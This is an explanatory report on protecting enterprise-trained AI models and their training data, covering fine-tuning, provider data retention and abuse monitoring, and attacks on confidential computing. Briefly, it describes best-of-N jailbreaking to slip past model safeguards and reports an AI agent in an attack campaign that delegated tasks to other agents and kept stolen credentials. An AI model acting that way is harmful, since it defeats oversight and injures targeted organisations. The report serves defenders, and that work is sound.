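# Security of Proprietary Enterprise Models: Protecting the Models and Their Training Data

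## What a proprietary enterprise model is and who handles it

A proprietary enterprise model is an artificial intelligence model that an organisation has trained, or paid another company to train, on its own confidential data, and that it means to keep for its own use or profit. The data might be contracts, source code, engineering specifications or decades of customer files. Thomson Reuters, the legal and business publisher, has one that reviews large collections of contracts during mergers. Cisco has a small one for cybersecurity, and Reddit has one that helps to moderate its forums. *What I learned from companies training their own models* (Lorica, 2026) describes these cases and several more. At the core of each of these models is a language model, a program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next token (a word or a piece of one).

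A proprietary enterprise model needs protection because it can reveal the records it was trained on and because it is itself worth stealing. How exposed it is depends first on what training involves and whose machines and staff have access to the data during the process.

### How confidential records become a model

A trained model consists mainly of its weights, a very large set of numbers, and anyone who holds them can run the model. Organisations rarely train a model from scratch. The companies in Lorica's account generally began with a base model, a general-purpose model that somebody else had trained on enormous amounts of text. Some base models, such as Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama, are open-weight, meaning that the maker publishes the weights for download. Others, such as Google's Gemini, are closed, meaning that the maker keeps the weights and customers can only send questions,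 read answers and buy whatever adaptation the maker offers.

Fine-tuning is further training of a base model on a smaller, specialised dataset. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the organisation supplies instructions paired with the answers it wants. Google Cloud's guide to tuning Gemini gives hundreds to thousands of examples as the typical size of an SFT dataset. For each pair, the training program computes the probability the model assigns to each token of the answer, then adjusts the weights slightly to make the answer more probable. SFT therefore trains the model to reproduce the organisation's own text, which is a serious concern when that text is secret.

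Reinforcement learning fine-tuning needs prompts but no written answers. The model produces several candidate responses to each prompt, a scoring program called a reward function rates them, and training makes the better-scoring kinds of response more likely. Google Cloud suggests using dozens to a few hundred prompts. The scoring rule, such as an insurer's private criteria for a good settlement, may be more sensitive than the text. Preference tuning uses pairs of responses with one marked as better. Lambert (2026), in *Pushing Frontiers in Open Language Model Post-Training*, calls all of these methods post-training.

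Some companies go further and continue the base model's original training on long passages of their own text. Thomson Reuters did this with a mixture of 200 billion tokens, after lighter fine-tuning had improved the targeted tasks but damaged other abilities. AWS, Amazon's cloud business, warns that a model can lose its general abilities if this stage uses only proprietary data, so teams usually mix in general text.

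An organisation could avoid all this by using retrieval, in which software looks up relevant documents and pastes them into each prompt while the base model stays unchanged. The documents are easy to delete because they are kept out of the weights. However, retrieval does not always work well enough. C3 AI, a business software company, has an internal programming system that does not appear in public training data. Lorica reports that retrieval alone passed 11 percent of the company's coding tests. Leading commercial models with agents and tools reached about 60 percent, but took roughly two minutes to respond.

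### Adapters, and an insurer with 5,000 claims reports

Changing every weight in a large model is expensive, so many organisations train an adapter instead, usually with LoRA (low-rank adaptation). If a layer multiplies its input by a matrix W with m rows and n columns, LoRA freezes W and adds to it the product of two thin matrices, B (m rows, r columns) and A (r rows, n columns), where the rank r is small. Training changes only A and B, which together hold r × (m + n) numbers. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix and a rank of 16, LoRA trains 131,072 numbers and leaves nearly 16.8 million frozen.

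A hypothetical insurer has 5,000 claims reports of about 2,000 characters each, containing names, injuries, settlement sums and the adjusters' reasoning about who was at fault. To get a model that drafts such reports, it fine-tunes an open-weight model of 8 billion parameters (another word for weights) with a rank-16 adapter on all the linear layers, which are the matrices like W above. If the model has the dimensions of Llama 3.1 8B, the adapter has about 1.31 million parameters in each of 32 layers, or about 42 million in total, which is roughly 0.5% of the model's size.

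At two bytes per number, the adapter takes up about 84 megabytes and the base model about 16 gigabytes. The 5,000 reports used to train the adapter come to about 10 megabytes of plain text, so the adapter is about eight times their size. The adapter is also the only part of the finished model that is not already public.

### Who runs the training

Three arrangements cover most of the field, though a good many services now fall between them.

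An organisation can train an open-weight base model in-house. Its data then never has to leave, but it must supply the expertise itself. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, started from the open model Kimi K2.5 and built much of its own training infrastructure. In-house training is realistic for the insurer because a job of that size fits on a single data-centre graphics processor. Thomson Reuters ran a larger project, with a core team of about 30 scientists and engineers. The final training run cost less than $450,000 in computing, but the company's technology chief put the cost of the whole two-year effort at about $40 million.

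Alternatively, it can fine-tune a closed model on the maker's own service. It uploads a dataset, and the maker trains the model and keeps it on its own machines. OpenAI is winding down its self-serve version of this service, and its *Deprecations* gives the timetable. Organisations that had never fine-tuned lost the option on 7 May 2026, and those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days lost it on 2 July. The remaining customers cannot start new jobs from 6 January 2027. Existing fine-tuned models run only until OpenAI retires their base models. OpenAI plans to shut down fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, among others, on 23 October 2026. Customers cannot move these models elsewhere because they never held the weights.

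Other makers are expanding their customization services. Google made reinforcement learning fine-tuning of Gemini available as a preview in its web console on 15 September, according to Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026). Microsoft still offers fine-tuning in Foundry, its AI platform, and its *AI on Azure* (2026) compares this with the company's other training products. Amazon gives customers deeper access to its models than most makers do. AWS's *Amazon Nova Forge* (2025) announced that customers can start from early, unfinished versions of Amazon's Nova models and mix their own data with Amazon's. They can also run reward functions in their own environment, which lets them keep a secret scoring rule there even though the model is held elsewhere. Reddit used Nova Forge to build its moderation model.

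The remaining arrangement is to have a vendor build the model. Mistral AI's *Mistral Forge* covers everything from pre-training to reinforcement learning, using the company's own training recipes. Mistral AI promises that customers keep control of the resulting models and can run them on their own infrastructure. How much the vendor's staff see depends on where the work happens and how much of the data preparation they do, which can't be determined from a product page.

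Services such as Tinker let customers train open models on rented machines. This growing business falls between in-house training and the maker's service. Thinking Machines Lab's *One Year of Tinker* (2026) describes four functions that the customer's code can call: one generates text, one computes how the weights should change, one applies the change and one saves the result. The customer keeps the dataset and the program that directs the training, while Tinker runs the processors and stores the saved versions. Thinking Machines Lab says that customers' data stays under their control and that the company never trains on it. But Tinker needs the training examples to compute how the weights should change, so the insurer's reports would still pass through its hardware, batch by batch.

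Together AI's *Together Post-Training* advertises much the same division of labour under the slogan "custom models you own". Google also tunes its open Gemma 4 models as a service (Google Cloud, *Supervised and distillation fine-tuning for open models*). In November Microsoft opened a public preview of Programmed Training, which *What's new in Microsoft Foundry* (Brady, 2026) sums up as "Write the loop and Foundry runs the GPUs".

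### What there is to protect, and who can reach it

Training leaves behind several sensitive objects. The first is the raw records, which the organisation cleans and arranges into a dataset of instructions and answers. This prepared dataset is often the most convenient thing for a thief to take, because somebody has already picked out the valuable parts. During training, the software saves checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at intermediate stages. Each checkpoint is a working model, and checkpoints are easy to forget. Training also produces the final weights or adapter, along with logs that may include sample records. Once the model is in daily use, further logs store its prompts and responses.

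The table shows who is technically able to reach each of these. It does not account for contracts that may forbid a provider's staff from looking.

| Asset | In-house, open base model | Maker's service, closed base model | Built by a vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw records | Owner | Owner, unless it uploads them unprepared | Owner, and the vendor if it helps to select or clean them |
| Prepared dataset | Owner | Owner and provider | Owner and vendor |
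| Checkpoints | Owner | Provider; the owner may choose among them | Vendor, and the owner if the contract says so |
| Final weights | Owner | Provider; the owner can use the model but does not hold the file | Owner, vendor or both, depending on contract and hosting |
| Logs | Owner | Provider, with a partial view for the owner | Whoever runs the training, then whoever hosts the model |

"Owner" includes database administrators, the engineers who run the training and, once the model is in use, every employee who can query it. The in-house column describes an owner that has its own machines. If the owner rents them from a cloud company, that company's operators also belong in every cell.

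One company may train a model and another may run it. The insurer could train its adapter in its own building and then give the file to a cloud host. Since October 2026, Microsoft has offered a service in preview that runs several adapters without separate computing capacity for each (Microsoft, *From fine-tuning to shared serving*, 2026).

### Disclosure of the data and loss of the model

Two different harms can follow, and a protection against one may do nothing about the other.

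Disclosure means that somebody learns what was in the confidential records. If a user gets the insurer's model to reveal a claimant's diagnosis, that is disclosure, even though nobody has taken the model. Loss of the model means that somebody else obtains it or a working imitation. A rival could train its own system on thousands of answers from the insurer's model and acquire much of its skill without recovering any claimant's name. Theft of the adapter file carries both risks, because the thief can run the model and search it for records for as long as they like.

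How serious each harm is depends on the organisation. For a hospital, disclosure would be the most serious. Thomson Reuters spent $40 million, mostly on things other than the final training run. A competitor that obtained its stolen weights would gain the product of that spending, but not the 3,000 legal and tax experts or the editorial archive needed to keep improving it.

Disclosure may be a bigger problem for enterprise models than for the base models they come from. *Beyond Data Privacy* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) surveyed research on membership inference, the task of deciding whether a given record was in a model's training data. In careful tests on individual records from pre-training, existing attacks did no better than guessing, but they did much better against fine-tuned models. Du and colleagues attribute this to smaller datasets and repeated passes over the same examples, both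 of which apply to the insurer's 5,000 reports.

### How cautious organisations are

Reports from the autumn of 2026 describe companies pulling back from outside AI providers. In September, Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia, Palantir, and others restrict advanced AI model usage over privacy concerns*, citing The Information, reported that some large customers of OpenAI and Anthropic had demanded assurances about their data, and some had limited which models employees could use and for which tasks. The immediate cause was Anthropic's decision in June to keep customers' exchanges with its most powerful models for 30 days. In October, *While OpenAI and Anthropic battle over data privacy* (Forlini, 2026) quoted an adviser to companies who described an "almost allergic reaction" to that rule. Executives told Forlini they feared their "secret sauce" would reach competitors, or that the AI companies would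 build rival products. Both AI companies say they do not train on enterprise customers' data, at least by default.

This testimony comes from a few people, some of them anonymous, and does not establish what share of organisations agree. Some of the most outspoken people also have a commercial interest. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Alex Karp of Palantir both warned companies in July against relying on the leading AI laboratories. By November, Microsoft's *From model choice to your durable advantage* (2026) was promoting Foundry as a way for customers to use their expertise without becoming more dependent on any one laboratory. The warnings may still be right, but they are weak evidence of what customers think.

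More importantly for enterprise models, nearly all of this worry concerns prompts. Employers fear that when an employee pastes a confidential document into a general-purpose assistant, the provider will keep it or use it to improve a shared model. In external training, by contrast, the organisation deliberately gives another company a whole curated dataset, or at least lets it pass through that company's machines, to make a model intended only for the organisation's own use. A promise not to train shared models on customers' data addresses the fear about prompts fairly directly, but it does not cover what the organisation's own model might later reveal or who holds the checkpoints.

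Choosing an open base model is poor evidence by itself that a company is afraid to share its data. Thomson Reuters and Cursor chose theirs after testing candidates on their own work. Some organisations with highly sensitive information have trained models with an outside developer. Mistral AI names the chip-equipment maker ASML and Singapore's defence research laboratory, DSO, among those that have worked with it to train models on proprietary data. Still, caution about prompts may well carry over to training, and Forlini reports growing interest in open models that companies can run on their own equipment.

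## What an outside training provider can see and keep

Suppose the insurer already has a fine-tuning account with OpenAI and uses it to train a model on its 5,000 claims reports. OpenAI is closing this service, but it publishes retention rules for each part, so the reports can be followed from one step to the next.

### From upload to daily use

The insurer can prepare the training data on its own machines. If its staff remove claimants' names and diagnoses before the upload, OpenAI never receives them.

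The insurer then uploads the finished dataset as a file. OpenAI keeps training files until the customer deletes them or they reach an expiry date the customer has set. It does not train its own models on them unless the customer opts in. These rules do not specify which OpenAI employees can open the file.

Ordinary processors can train only on decrypted text, so encrypting the stored file doesn't protect it while the job is running. Some newer hardware can hide data from the company that operates it. OpenAI keeps the data attached to a fine-tuning job until the customer deletes it. It lists no separate retention period for checkpoints, so the insurer should assume that they are kept as long as the job's other data.

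Evaluation can create another copy of the insurer's data. To test the model, the insurer would normally hold back a few hundred real reports and compare the model's drafts with them. If it does this on OpenAI's evaluation service, those reports also stay there until somebody deletes them. The insurer could easily delete the training file and forget the evaluation set.

Once adjusters start using the model, they send it new claims every day. By default, OpenAI logs prompts and responses for up to 30 days to look for abuse. The logs may also contain results from its classifiers, programs that sort text into categories such as harmless or suspicious. The Responses API, one of the interfaces for querying models, separately stores exchanges for at least 30 days unless the customer turns this off.

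| Step | What OpenAI stores | For how long | Can zero data retention prevent it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Upload | Training file | Until the customer deletes it or it expires | No |
| Training | Data attached to the job | Until the customer deletes it | No |
| Evaluation | Test data and results | Until the customer deletes them | No |
| Daily use | Prompts and responses | Usually up to 30 days | Yes, for approved customers |

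OpenAI lets customers encrypt the data its features store with keys from their own key-management system, except in some products, including fine-tuning on images. If the insurer used such a key, it could make the stored copy of its reports unreadable by withdrawing access to the key, but that would not undo anything that happened while the reports were readable.

### Zero data retention stops at prompts and responses

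Zero data retention (ZDR) is a provider's promise not to keep a customer's prompts and responses after processing them. It does not cover the insurer's training file. OpenAI lists files, fine-tuning jobs and evaluations as ineligible, and warns that ineligible features may still store data when ZDR is on. For these features, ZDR only keeps the customer's content out of OpenAI's abuse-monitoring logs.

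ZDR could hardly cover the fine-tuned model either, because the provider has to keep the weights to answer the customer's next question. It can cover the questions the customer sends. A provider can therefore truthfully say that an account has ZDR while holding a complete training set and a model trained on it.

Even for prompts, OpenAI customers need prior approval for ZDR. Anthropic's *Zero data retention* says that for Claude Code, the company's programming tool, only qualified accounts can have ZDR and Anthropic must switch it on. Anthropic may still store exchanges to comply with the law or combat misuse. *What Zero Data Retention Actually Buys You*, by the consultancy Convective, points out that OpenAI's automated safety systems still process the content, although OpenAI promises that its personnel will not review it.

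Smaller exceptions also apply. OpenAI's processors may hold an encrypted intermediate form of a prompt for up to 24 hours to avoid repeating work on long prompts. OpenAI also scans uploaded images for child sexual abuse material and keeps any suspected match for a person to review, because the law requires it to report such material. An insurer whose adjusters attach photographs of injuries to prompts therefore can't guarantee claimants that nobody at OpenAI will see them.

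### The dispute over 30 days of prompts

The retention dispute of 2026 was about prompts to general-purpose models, but it can also affect training data. Suppose the insurer trains its model in-house but uses Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 to turn old reports into pairs of instructions and answers. Every report then reaches Anthropic as a prompt, so the retention rule for prompts applies to the training data.

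On 9 June 2026 Anthropic began keeping all prompts to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, and their outputs, for 30 days. The two share one underlying model, but Fable has additional safeguards and is on general sale, while only approved partners can use Mythos. The rule applied on other companies' clouds as well as on Anthropic's own service, though on Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud the stored data stayed with the cloud company. The analyst firm Forrester told its clients in *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* that the rule overrode earlier zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep zero retention only by staying with older models.

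Under Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, none of the company's personnel can read the stored text by default. A small group of approved reviewers may open a conversation through a controlled route, for example when an automated system has flagged it, and a log they cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged it or the law requires the company to keep it.

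Anthropic's reason is that some attacks can't be detected from any single request. In best-of-N jailbreaking, an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden prompt, hoping one will get past the model's safeguards. One failed attempt may look trivial, but hundreds together are clearly an attack. An espionage or extortion campaign can likewise consist of many ordinary-looking tasks spread over several accounts. A safety system can't connect these requests if it discards each exchange before processing the next.

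This is a strong argument, and real cases support it. *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an operation from Anthropic's September threat report that targeted about 50 organisations. An AI agent (a model that carries out tasks by itself) delegated parts of the attack to other agents and kept stolen credentials from one session to the next. Customers can also be victims, because a thief with an employee's credentials can use the company's own account. Anthropic says this is hard to detect without monitoring for abnormal traffic. Similar monitoring could protect the insurer if somebody used a stolen login to query its model.

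OpenAI agreed that exchanges need to be compared over time. Channel Insider's *OpenAI Challenges Anthropic’s Data Retention Approach With a Privacy-Focused Alternative* repeats OpenAI's example of somebody who asks about weaknesses in a company's software in one conversation and about remote access or security tools in another. Anthropic had acknowledged in a risk report that its retention rule would be unpopular but considered it essential. The need to compare exchanges does not determine where the record should be kept, who should be able to read it or why 30 days is the right period. The two companies came to differ mainly on the first two points.

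#### OpenAI's Private Safety Processing

On 19 August OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing (PSP). OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) presented it as a way to look for patterns across related exchanges while still offering zero data retention (ZDR). Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) contrasted it with Anthropic's rule.

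Convective explains the mechanism using OpenAI's implementation guide. When a classifier flags an exchange as suspicious, or a sampling rule selects one, the system encrypts the prompt and response and writes them to the customer's own cloud storage, with an expiry date 30 days later. The customer must not delete the record before then. OpenAI keeps an index entry and a reference to the storage location so that its automated systems can find the record and compare it with others.

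If the customer manages its own key, OpenAI's key alone cannot decrypt the record. When the system detects a risk, OpenAI learns the alert's category and severity. The customer receives the full alert and can decide whether to share the underlying text, for instance to appeal a suspension. OpenAI also announced a version in which it stores the encrypted content while the customer controls the keys.

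After written notice, OpenAI can make a model ineligible for ZDR for a particular customer. In one variant, OpenAI then stores that customer's content on its own infrastructure but excludes it from human review unless the law requires otherwise. In another, which it calls Safety Retention, employees may read exchanges that its classifiers have flagged. OpenAI reserves this variant for cases where it is reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. A customer that has read only the August announcement could easily miss these provisions.

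#### Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards

On 1 September, Anthropic responded to its customers' objections with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS). Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* reports that the company consulted more than 100 customers, including large banks. Many understood the case for monitoring, but those in regulated industries found it hard to let another company hold the data.

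EFS stores prompts and outputs in a cloud account that the customer controls, under the customer's encryption keys and access rules. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for signs of serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, or the use of stolen credentials. They send what they find straight to the customer, whose staff investigate. Anthropic does not charge for EFS, but the customer pays its cloud provider for the storage.

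The alert, which Anthropic calls a Safety Case, contains no prompts or responses, according to Pogorelec. Neither Anthropic's staff nor the cloud provider's can review the stored conversations. On Amazon Bedrock and Google Cloud, the cloud company runs the monitoring and the data never leaves its environment. Anthropic's announcement is less exact than OpenAI's about what the provider learns when an alert goes out. Customers also have to choose each protection separately: storage in their own account, their own keys and fully automated review.

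The two systems seem to differ in how much they record. PSP, according to Convective, records only the exchanges it has flagged or sampled, while EFS works on all the stored traffic. A fuller record should make it easier to reconstruct a slow attack, but it also gives the customer more confidential text to protect.

In both systems, the provider's software still has to read the text. The customer's key keeps out the provider's employees and anyone who steals the stored file, but the customer has to trust that the software does only what the provider describes. In CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026), the analyst Sanchit Vir Gogia judges OpenAI's design entirely feasible but difficult to verify. Gogia adds that no system can detect behaviour over time without retaining some information.

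*Claude Fable 5 data retention may move to your cloud, not vanish* (Popular AI, 2026) objected to Anthropic's plan on similar grounds, because the copy would still be compulsory in the customer's cloud. Moving the copy would be an improvement for the insurer, since its own security staff would control access. But a claimant who sued the insurer might ask a court for those records, and a thief who broke into its cloud account would find them.

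#### Where both companies stand in December

OpenAI began rolling out PSP in phases on 22 September and now lists it as a form of ZDR. Customers who want it must set up their own storage. EFS entered public beta in late November. Bonifacic (2026) reported the change on 23 November in *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use*. EFS works on Anthropic's own platform, Amazon's and Google's, with support for Microsoft Foundry still to come.

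The 30-day rule is still the default for every model on Anthropic's *Covered Models* list, which now includes Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2. Eligible customers may use the Fable models with ordinary ZDR for their internal business applications until they move to EFS, but Anthropic can change or withdraw this arrangement. The insurer could therefore get quite different treatment for the same reports depending on the model, the platform and its own eligibility.

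None of this has changed the rules for uploaded training sets. OpenAI lists training files and fine-tuning jobs as ineligible for both zero data retention (ZDR) and its private forms of retention.

### What a provider can learn without training on the data

Satya Nadella based his July warning about AI laboratories on what he called the "Reverse Information Paradox". The name refers to a problem that the economist Kenneth Arrow described in 1962. A buyer cannot judge what information is worth until the seller reveals it, and by then the buyer has it for nothing. With AI, the buyer is the one at risk, because a company has to reveal its own knowledge to get useful work out of a model, and the seller may end up with that knowledge as well as the fee.

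The laboratories respond that they have promised not to train on customers' data without permission. OpenAI has applied this promise to its API, the interface that customers' software uses to reach its models, since 1 March 2023. Anthropic says that it has never trained on enterprise data without explicit permission and never will. It also denies that it adopted the 30-day rule in order to train on that data. For EFS, Pogorelec reports a further commitment not to use the stored content to train safety classifiers.

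This answers the most direct version of Nadella's worry, provided the companies keep their word. Microsoft has a commercial reason to stress that worry, since it sells Foundry as the alternative, but a company that trains its model on Foundry has to trust Microsoft with the same records it might have given to OpenAI.

A provider's promise about training does not cover what it can learn from metadata, which is information about how a customer uses a service. OpenAI distinguishes customer content from "system data", which includes analytics, usage statistics, billing information and support requests. A customer's choice of storage region applies to its content but not to system data.

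Some of this data can reveal details of the insurer's business. A sudden rise in its queries after a storm would indicate how many claims it was receiving. Repeated training jobs would suggest that the model was important to the business, or that it was not working well. OpenAI's definition of system data also includes the schema of a structured output, which is the template of fields a customer wants the model to fill in. If the insurer's template had fields for prior claims, signs of exaggeration and the likelihood of a lawsuit, it would reveal much of what adjusters weigh when they settle a case, even with every claimant's details removed.

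Usage patterns across thousands of customers could show a provider which industries pay most for AI and which tasks they use it for. That would help it decide which product to build next, without training on a single report. Nothing in the companies' published terms shows that either does this. But a promise not to train on customers' content would not forbid it, so a customer worried about competition needs a separate contractual limit on the use of metadata.

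The insurer can check some of what a provider tells it. It can look at each project's retention setting, delete its files and confirm that they are gone from its account. If the insurer keeps the records in its own cloud storage, the storage logs will show when the provider's systems read them. Anthropic offers eligible organisations logs of access to the data it holds. These checks can help a customer catch a wrong setting or unexpected access.

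It is much harder to confirm that nobody made another copy while the text was readable, or that the records were not used to train the provider's next base model. Testing that model would probably not help, because membership inference works so poorly on pre-training data that an insurer would learn almost nothing from a negative result. For these promises, customers depend on contracts, outside auditors and the damage a provider would suffer if caught lying.

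### Court orders and subcontractors

A provider may also have to keep data that it promised to delete. OpenAI keeps abuse-monitoring logs for up to 30 days, unless the law requires it to keep them longer or it needs them to protect its services or other people. Anthropic makes similar exceptions.

A court order can override a provider's usual deletion of customer data. On 13 May 2025, in The New York Times's copyright case against OpenAI, a federal magistrate judge in New York ordered the company to preserve output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, including conversations users had asked it to erase. The order applied to consumer versions of ChatGPT and to API customers without zero data retention (ZDR). OpenAI said it did not affect ChatGPT Enterprise or API customers with ZDR. The duty to preserve new logs ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI had to keep the logs it had already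 preserved. In a separate ruling that November, the judge ordered OpenAI to give the plaintiffs 20 million consumer conversations with identifying details removed.

Most of the people whose conversations OpenAI preserved had nothing to do with the lawsuit. ZDR gave real protection here, because a company cannot hand over text it never stored. The order did not concern training files, but if a provider stores a dataset until the customer deletes it, a court could order the provider to preserve it. The insurer can reduce this risk by deleting its files as soon as the job is finished, although an order might arrive first.

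Even if the insurer contracts with only one provider, its reports can pass through other companies' systems. OpenAI uses a subcontractor, the network company Cloudflare, to decrypt requests to its US and European addresses within the chosen region. If a customer connects a model to outside tools, the companies behind those tools apply their own retention rules to whatever they receive.

Contractors that help prepare training data are a particular concern because they work with readable text, often the most valuable part of it. Mercor recruits doctors, lawyers and other specialists to write and grade training material for AI laboratories. In March 2026 it confirmed a security breach linked to LiteLLM, an open-source program that connects software to AI models. Attackers had put malicious code into published versions of LiteLLM, and Mercor described itself as one of thousands of companies affected.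 The extortion group Lapsus$ claimed to have Mercor's data, and Meta paused its work with the company.

The attackers did not need to break into any of the laboratories Mercor served. An insurer that hired a similar firm to label its claims reports would be relying on that firm's security and on all the software it had installed. OpenAI's or Anthropic's retention promises would not apply to the copy on the contractor's machines.

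## Training without showing the data to the provider

An insurer that sends readable reports to a training provider has to trust the provider's promises about how it will handle them. Three approaches are meant to reduce the need for that trust. Confidential computing trains the model inside hardware that keeps the machine's operator away from the data. Federated and modular training leave the records on their owner's machines and share only what a model has learned from them. With encrypted computation, the provider does arithmetic on data it can't read.

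Confidential computing is the only practical option today for a job like the insurer's on rented machines. But researchers have broken it repeatedly since 2025, once with a device that costs less than $200 to build.

### How confidential computing works

On an ordinary rented server, the hypervisor (the program that divides the machine among its customers) can read everything those customers have in memory, and so can anyone who controls the hypervisor.

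Confidential computing starts with memory encryption. The processor encrypts data before writing it to memory and decrypts it when reading it back, using keys that the hypervisor never has. Anyone who copies the memory gets only encrypted data.

A hostile hypervisor could still cause harm by moving pieces of encrypted memory around or replacing them with old copies. The processor therefore also isolates the customer's virtual machine, the simulated computer that runs the customer's software. Intel's technology for this is Trust Domain Extensions (TDX) and AMD's is SEV-SNP. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (Shen and Qin, 2026) explains that SEV-SNP keeps a table of who owns each page of physical memory, and that the hardware enforces this ownership against the hypervisor. A virtual machine with these protections is called a confidential virtual machine.

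Language models train mostly on graphics processors (GPUs), so the protection has to extend to them. *C8s* (2026), a design for running clusters of confidential machines, describes how Nvidia's protected mode does this. The GPU shuts the host's hypervisor and operating system out of its protected memory, and the hardware encrypts everything that passes between the GPU and the CPU. In servers with several of Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs, the hardware also encrypts traffic between the GPUs.

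The insurer still can't see whether the remote machine has any of these protections, so it relies on attestation, the hardware's signed statement of what code is running. At launch, the processor computes a fingerprint of the software it has loaded and signs it together with its firmware version. A chain of certificates connects the signature to the chip maker. The GPU signs a separate report that it is in protected mode. The insurer checks the signatures and compares the fingerprint with that of a training program it has already inspected.

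The insurer releases the data key only at this point. It encrypted its 5,000 reports before uploading them, and it now sends the key over a connection that should end inside the confidential virtual machine. The program decrypts the reports, trains the adapter and encrypts the result before saving it. If everything works, the provider is left with two encrypted files and a record of how long the job took.

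Attestation identifies the program but does not show that it is harmless. A program that wrote sample reports to an ordinary log would still have a valid attestation, so somebody the insurer trusts has to read the code.

### Slowdowns in training and in serving

The best figures for training come from *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026). Asad and Grunseid ran the same jobs with protection on and off, on one server with eight B200 GPUs. They work for Confidential.ai, a confidential computing vendor with an interest in the result.

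| Model | Seconds per training step, unprotected | Protected | Slowdown |
|---|---|---|---|
| 41 billion parameters, 16-bit arithmetic | 13.95 | 15.8 | 13% |
| About 43 billion parameters, mixture of experts | 2.16 | 2.40 | 11% |
| 41 billion parameters, 8-bit arithmetic | 14.5 | 18.0 | 24% |

A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its parts for each token. Asad and Grunseid attribute the whole slowdown in protected training to encrypting the traffic between GPUs, since the calculations inside each GPU ran as fast as before. They recommend 16-bit arithmetic for protected training because the 8-bit version slows down more.

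The insurer's adapter fits on a single GPU, so it would avoid this overhead. Each command the processor sends to the GPU would still take about 12 microseconds longer. Asad and Grunseid did not time adapter training, so the insurer's total overhead is uncertain, though probably low. A project that needs several servers could have more overhead than the table shows, because protected mode blocks the direct route by which GPUs in different servers normally exchange data and forces the traffic through the processors. Nobody in this study measured how much that slows training.

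The overhead of protection is different for serving, which means answering queries with a finished model. On the B200s, it was 1 to 3 percent with well-configured software and 30 to 40 percent with standard software. Most of the difference came from how tokens are copied. An unprotected GPU copies each finished token back to the processor while it computes the next one, but a protected GPU has to wait for the copy unless programmers rewrite that step.

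Results for the older H100 also vary. *Confidential LLM Inference* (Chrapek and Copik, 2025) reports 4 to 8 percent lower throughput, while *Benchmarking Confidential GPU Inference on NVIDIA H100 under Intel TDX* (2026) reports reductions of 17.7 percent for one model and 21.1 percent for another. Software differences may explain some of this gap too. Even the worst training overhead in the table is tolerable for a job that costs a few hundred dollars, so it matters more whether the protection holds.

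### Attacks through the memory modules

Intel and AMD gave up some of the protections of earlier designs to cover the large memories of modern servers. Their memory encryption is deterministic, so the same data at the same address always produces the same ciphertext. An attacker who watches the traffic between processor and memory can gradually build a dictionary that matches ciphertexts to their contents.

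In 2025 two academic teams attacked the memory connection using interposers, small circuit boards that sit between a memory module and the rest of the machine. The WireTap team, from Georgia Tech and Purdue, only read the traffic, while the Battering RAM team, from KU Leuven and Birmingham, tampered with it. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of their equipment at $50 to $1,000, and KU Leuven reports that its module cost less than 50 euros. WireTap broke SGX, an older Intel technology that protects individual programs, and Battering RAM worked against SGX and AMD's SEV. Both attacks used servers with DDR4, the previous generation of memory.

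*TEE.fail*, by Chuang, Seto and colleagues, extended the WireTap method to DDR5 memory and current confidential virtual machines. They built their interposer for under $1,000 from second-hand parts, using tweezers and a simple soldering iron. The attacker needs physical access to the server and control of its operating system, both of which a dishonest provider would have.

With this equipment, the team extracted an attestation signing key from an Intel machine whose official status was fully up to date. They could use it to sign a false attestation that an unprotected machine had TDX protection. They could also present a genuine Nvidia attestation from a different computer as their own. Software that checked both attestations accepted them while the workload ran without protection. If a provider did this to the insurer, the insurer would verify the attestation, release its key and unknowingly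 give the provider 5,000 readable reports. On AMD's newer Zen 5 processors, the team extracted signing keys from software running inside a confidential virtual machine.

The chip makers answered that their products don't promise protection against such attacks. Intel's security notice, *TEE.fail* (2025), also the attack's name, left the company's position on physical attacks unchanged. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) ruled out any mitigation. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel also indicated that it can't change the encryption in existing processors with an update.

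This answer is reasonable if the customer trusts whoever guards the data centre and fears only remote intruders. It is less helpful to a customer who bought confidential computing to avoid trusting the provider, because the provider controls the building. Some services now accept attestation only from processors known to be in secure locations. This makes forgery harder, but the customer is again relying on the operator of that location.

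In September 2026, *DDRop* (De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues, 2026) made a physical attack cheaper and harder to notice. It uses an interposer that silently discards selected writes to memory, so the processor keeps reading the old data. The memory encryption in TDX and SEV-SNP can't distinguish that old data from current data. On Intel machines, the researchers used the interposer to forge attestation reports. Earlier DDR5 interposers forced the memory to run slowly, which a customer might notice, but this one runs at full speed and takes minutes to install. The Hacker News' *Confidential Computing* gives its cost as under $200 and notes that the attacker must already control the server's software.

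### Attacks through software alone

The chip makers can't dismiss software attacks in the same way, because confidential virtual machines are supposed to protect against a hostile hypervisor. Several such attacks on AMD processors appeared in 2026.

CISPA's *StackWarp* (2026) describes a flaw in every generation of AMD processor from Zen 1 to Zen 5. A malicious host can alter the stack pointer, which a program uses to track its place in memory, to run its own code inside the customer's protected machine. In *FABRICKED*, Schlüter, Wech and Shinde misdirected data on the chip's internal network so that AMD's security coprocessor failed to set up the protections properly. They could then read and change the customer's memory and forge attestation reports.

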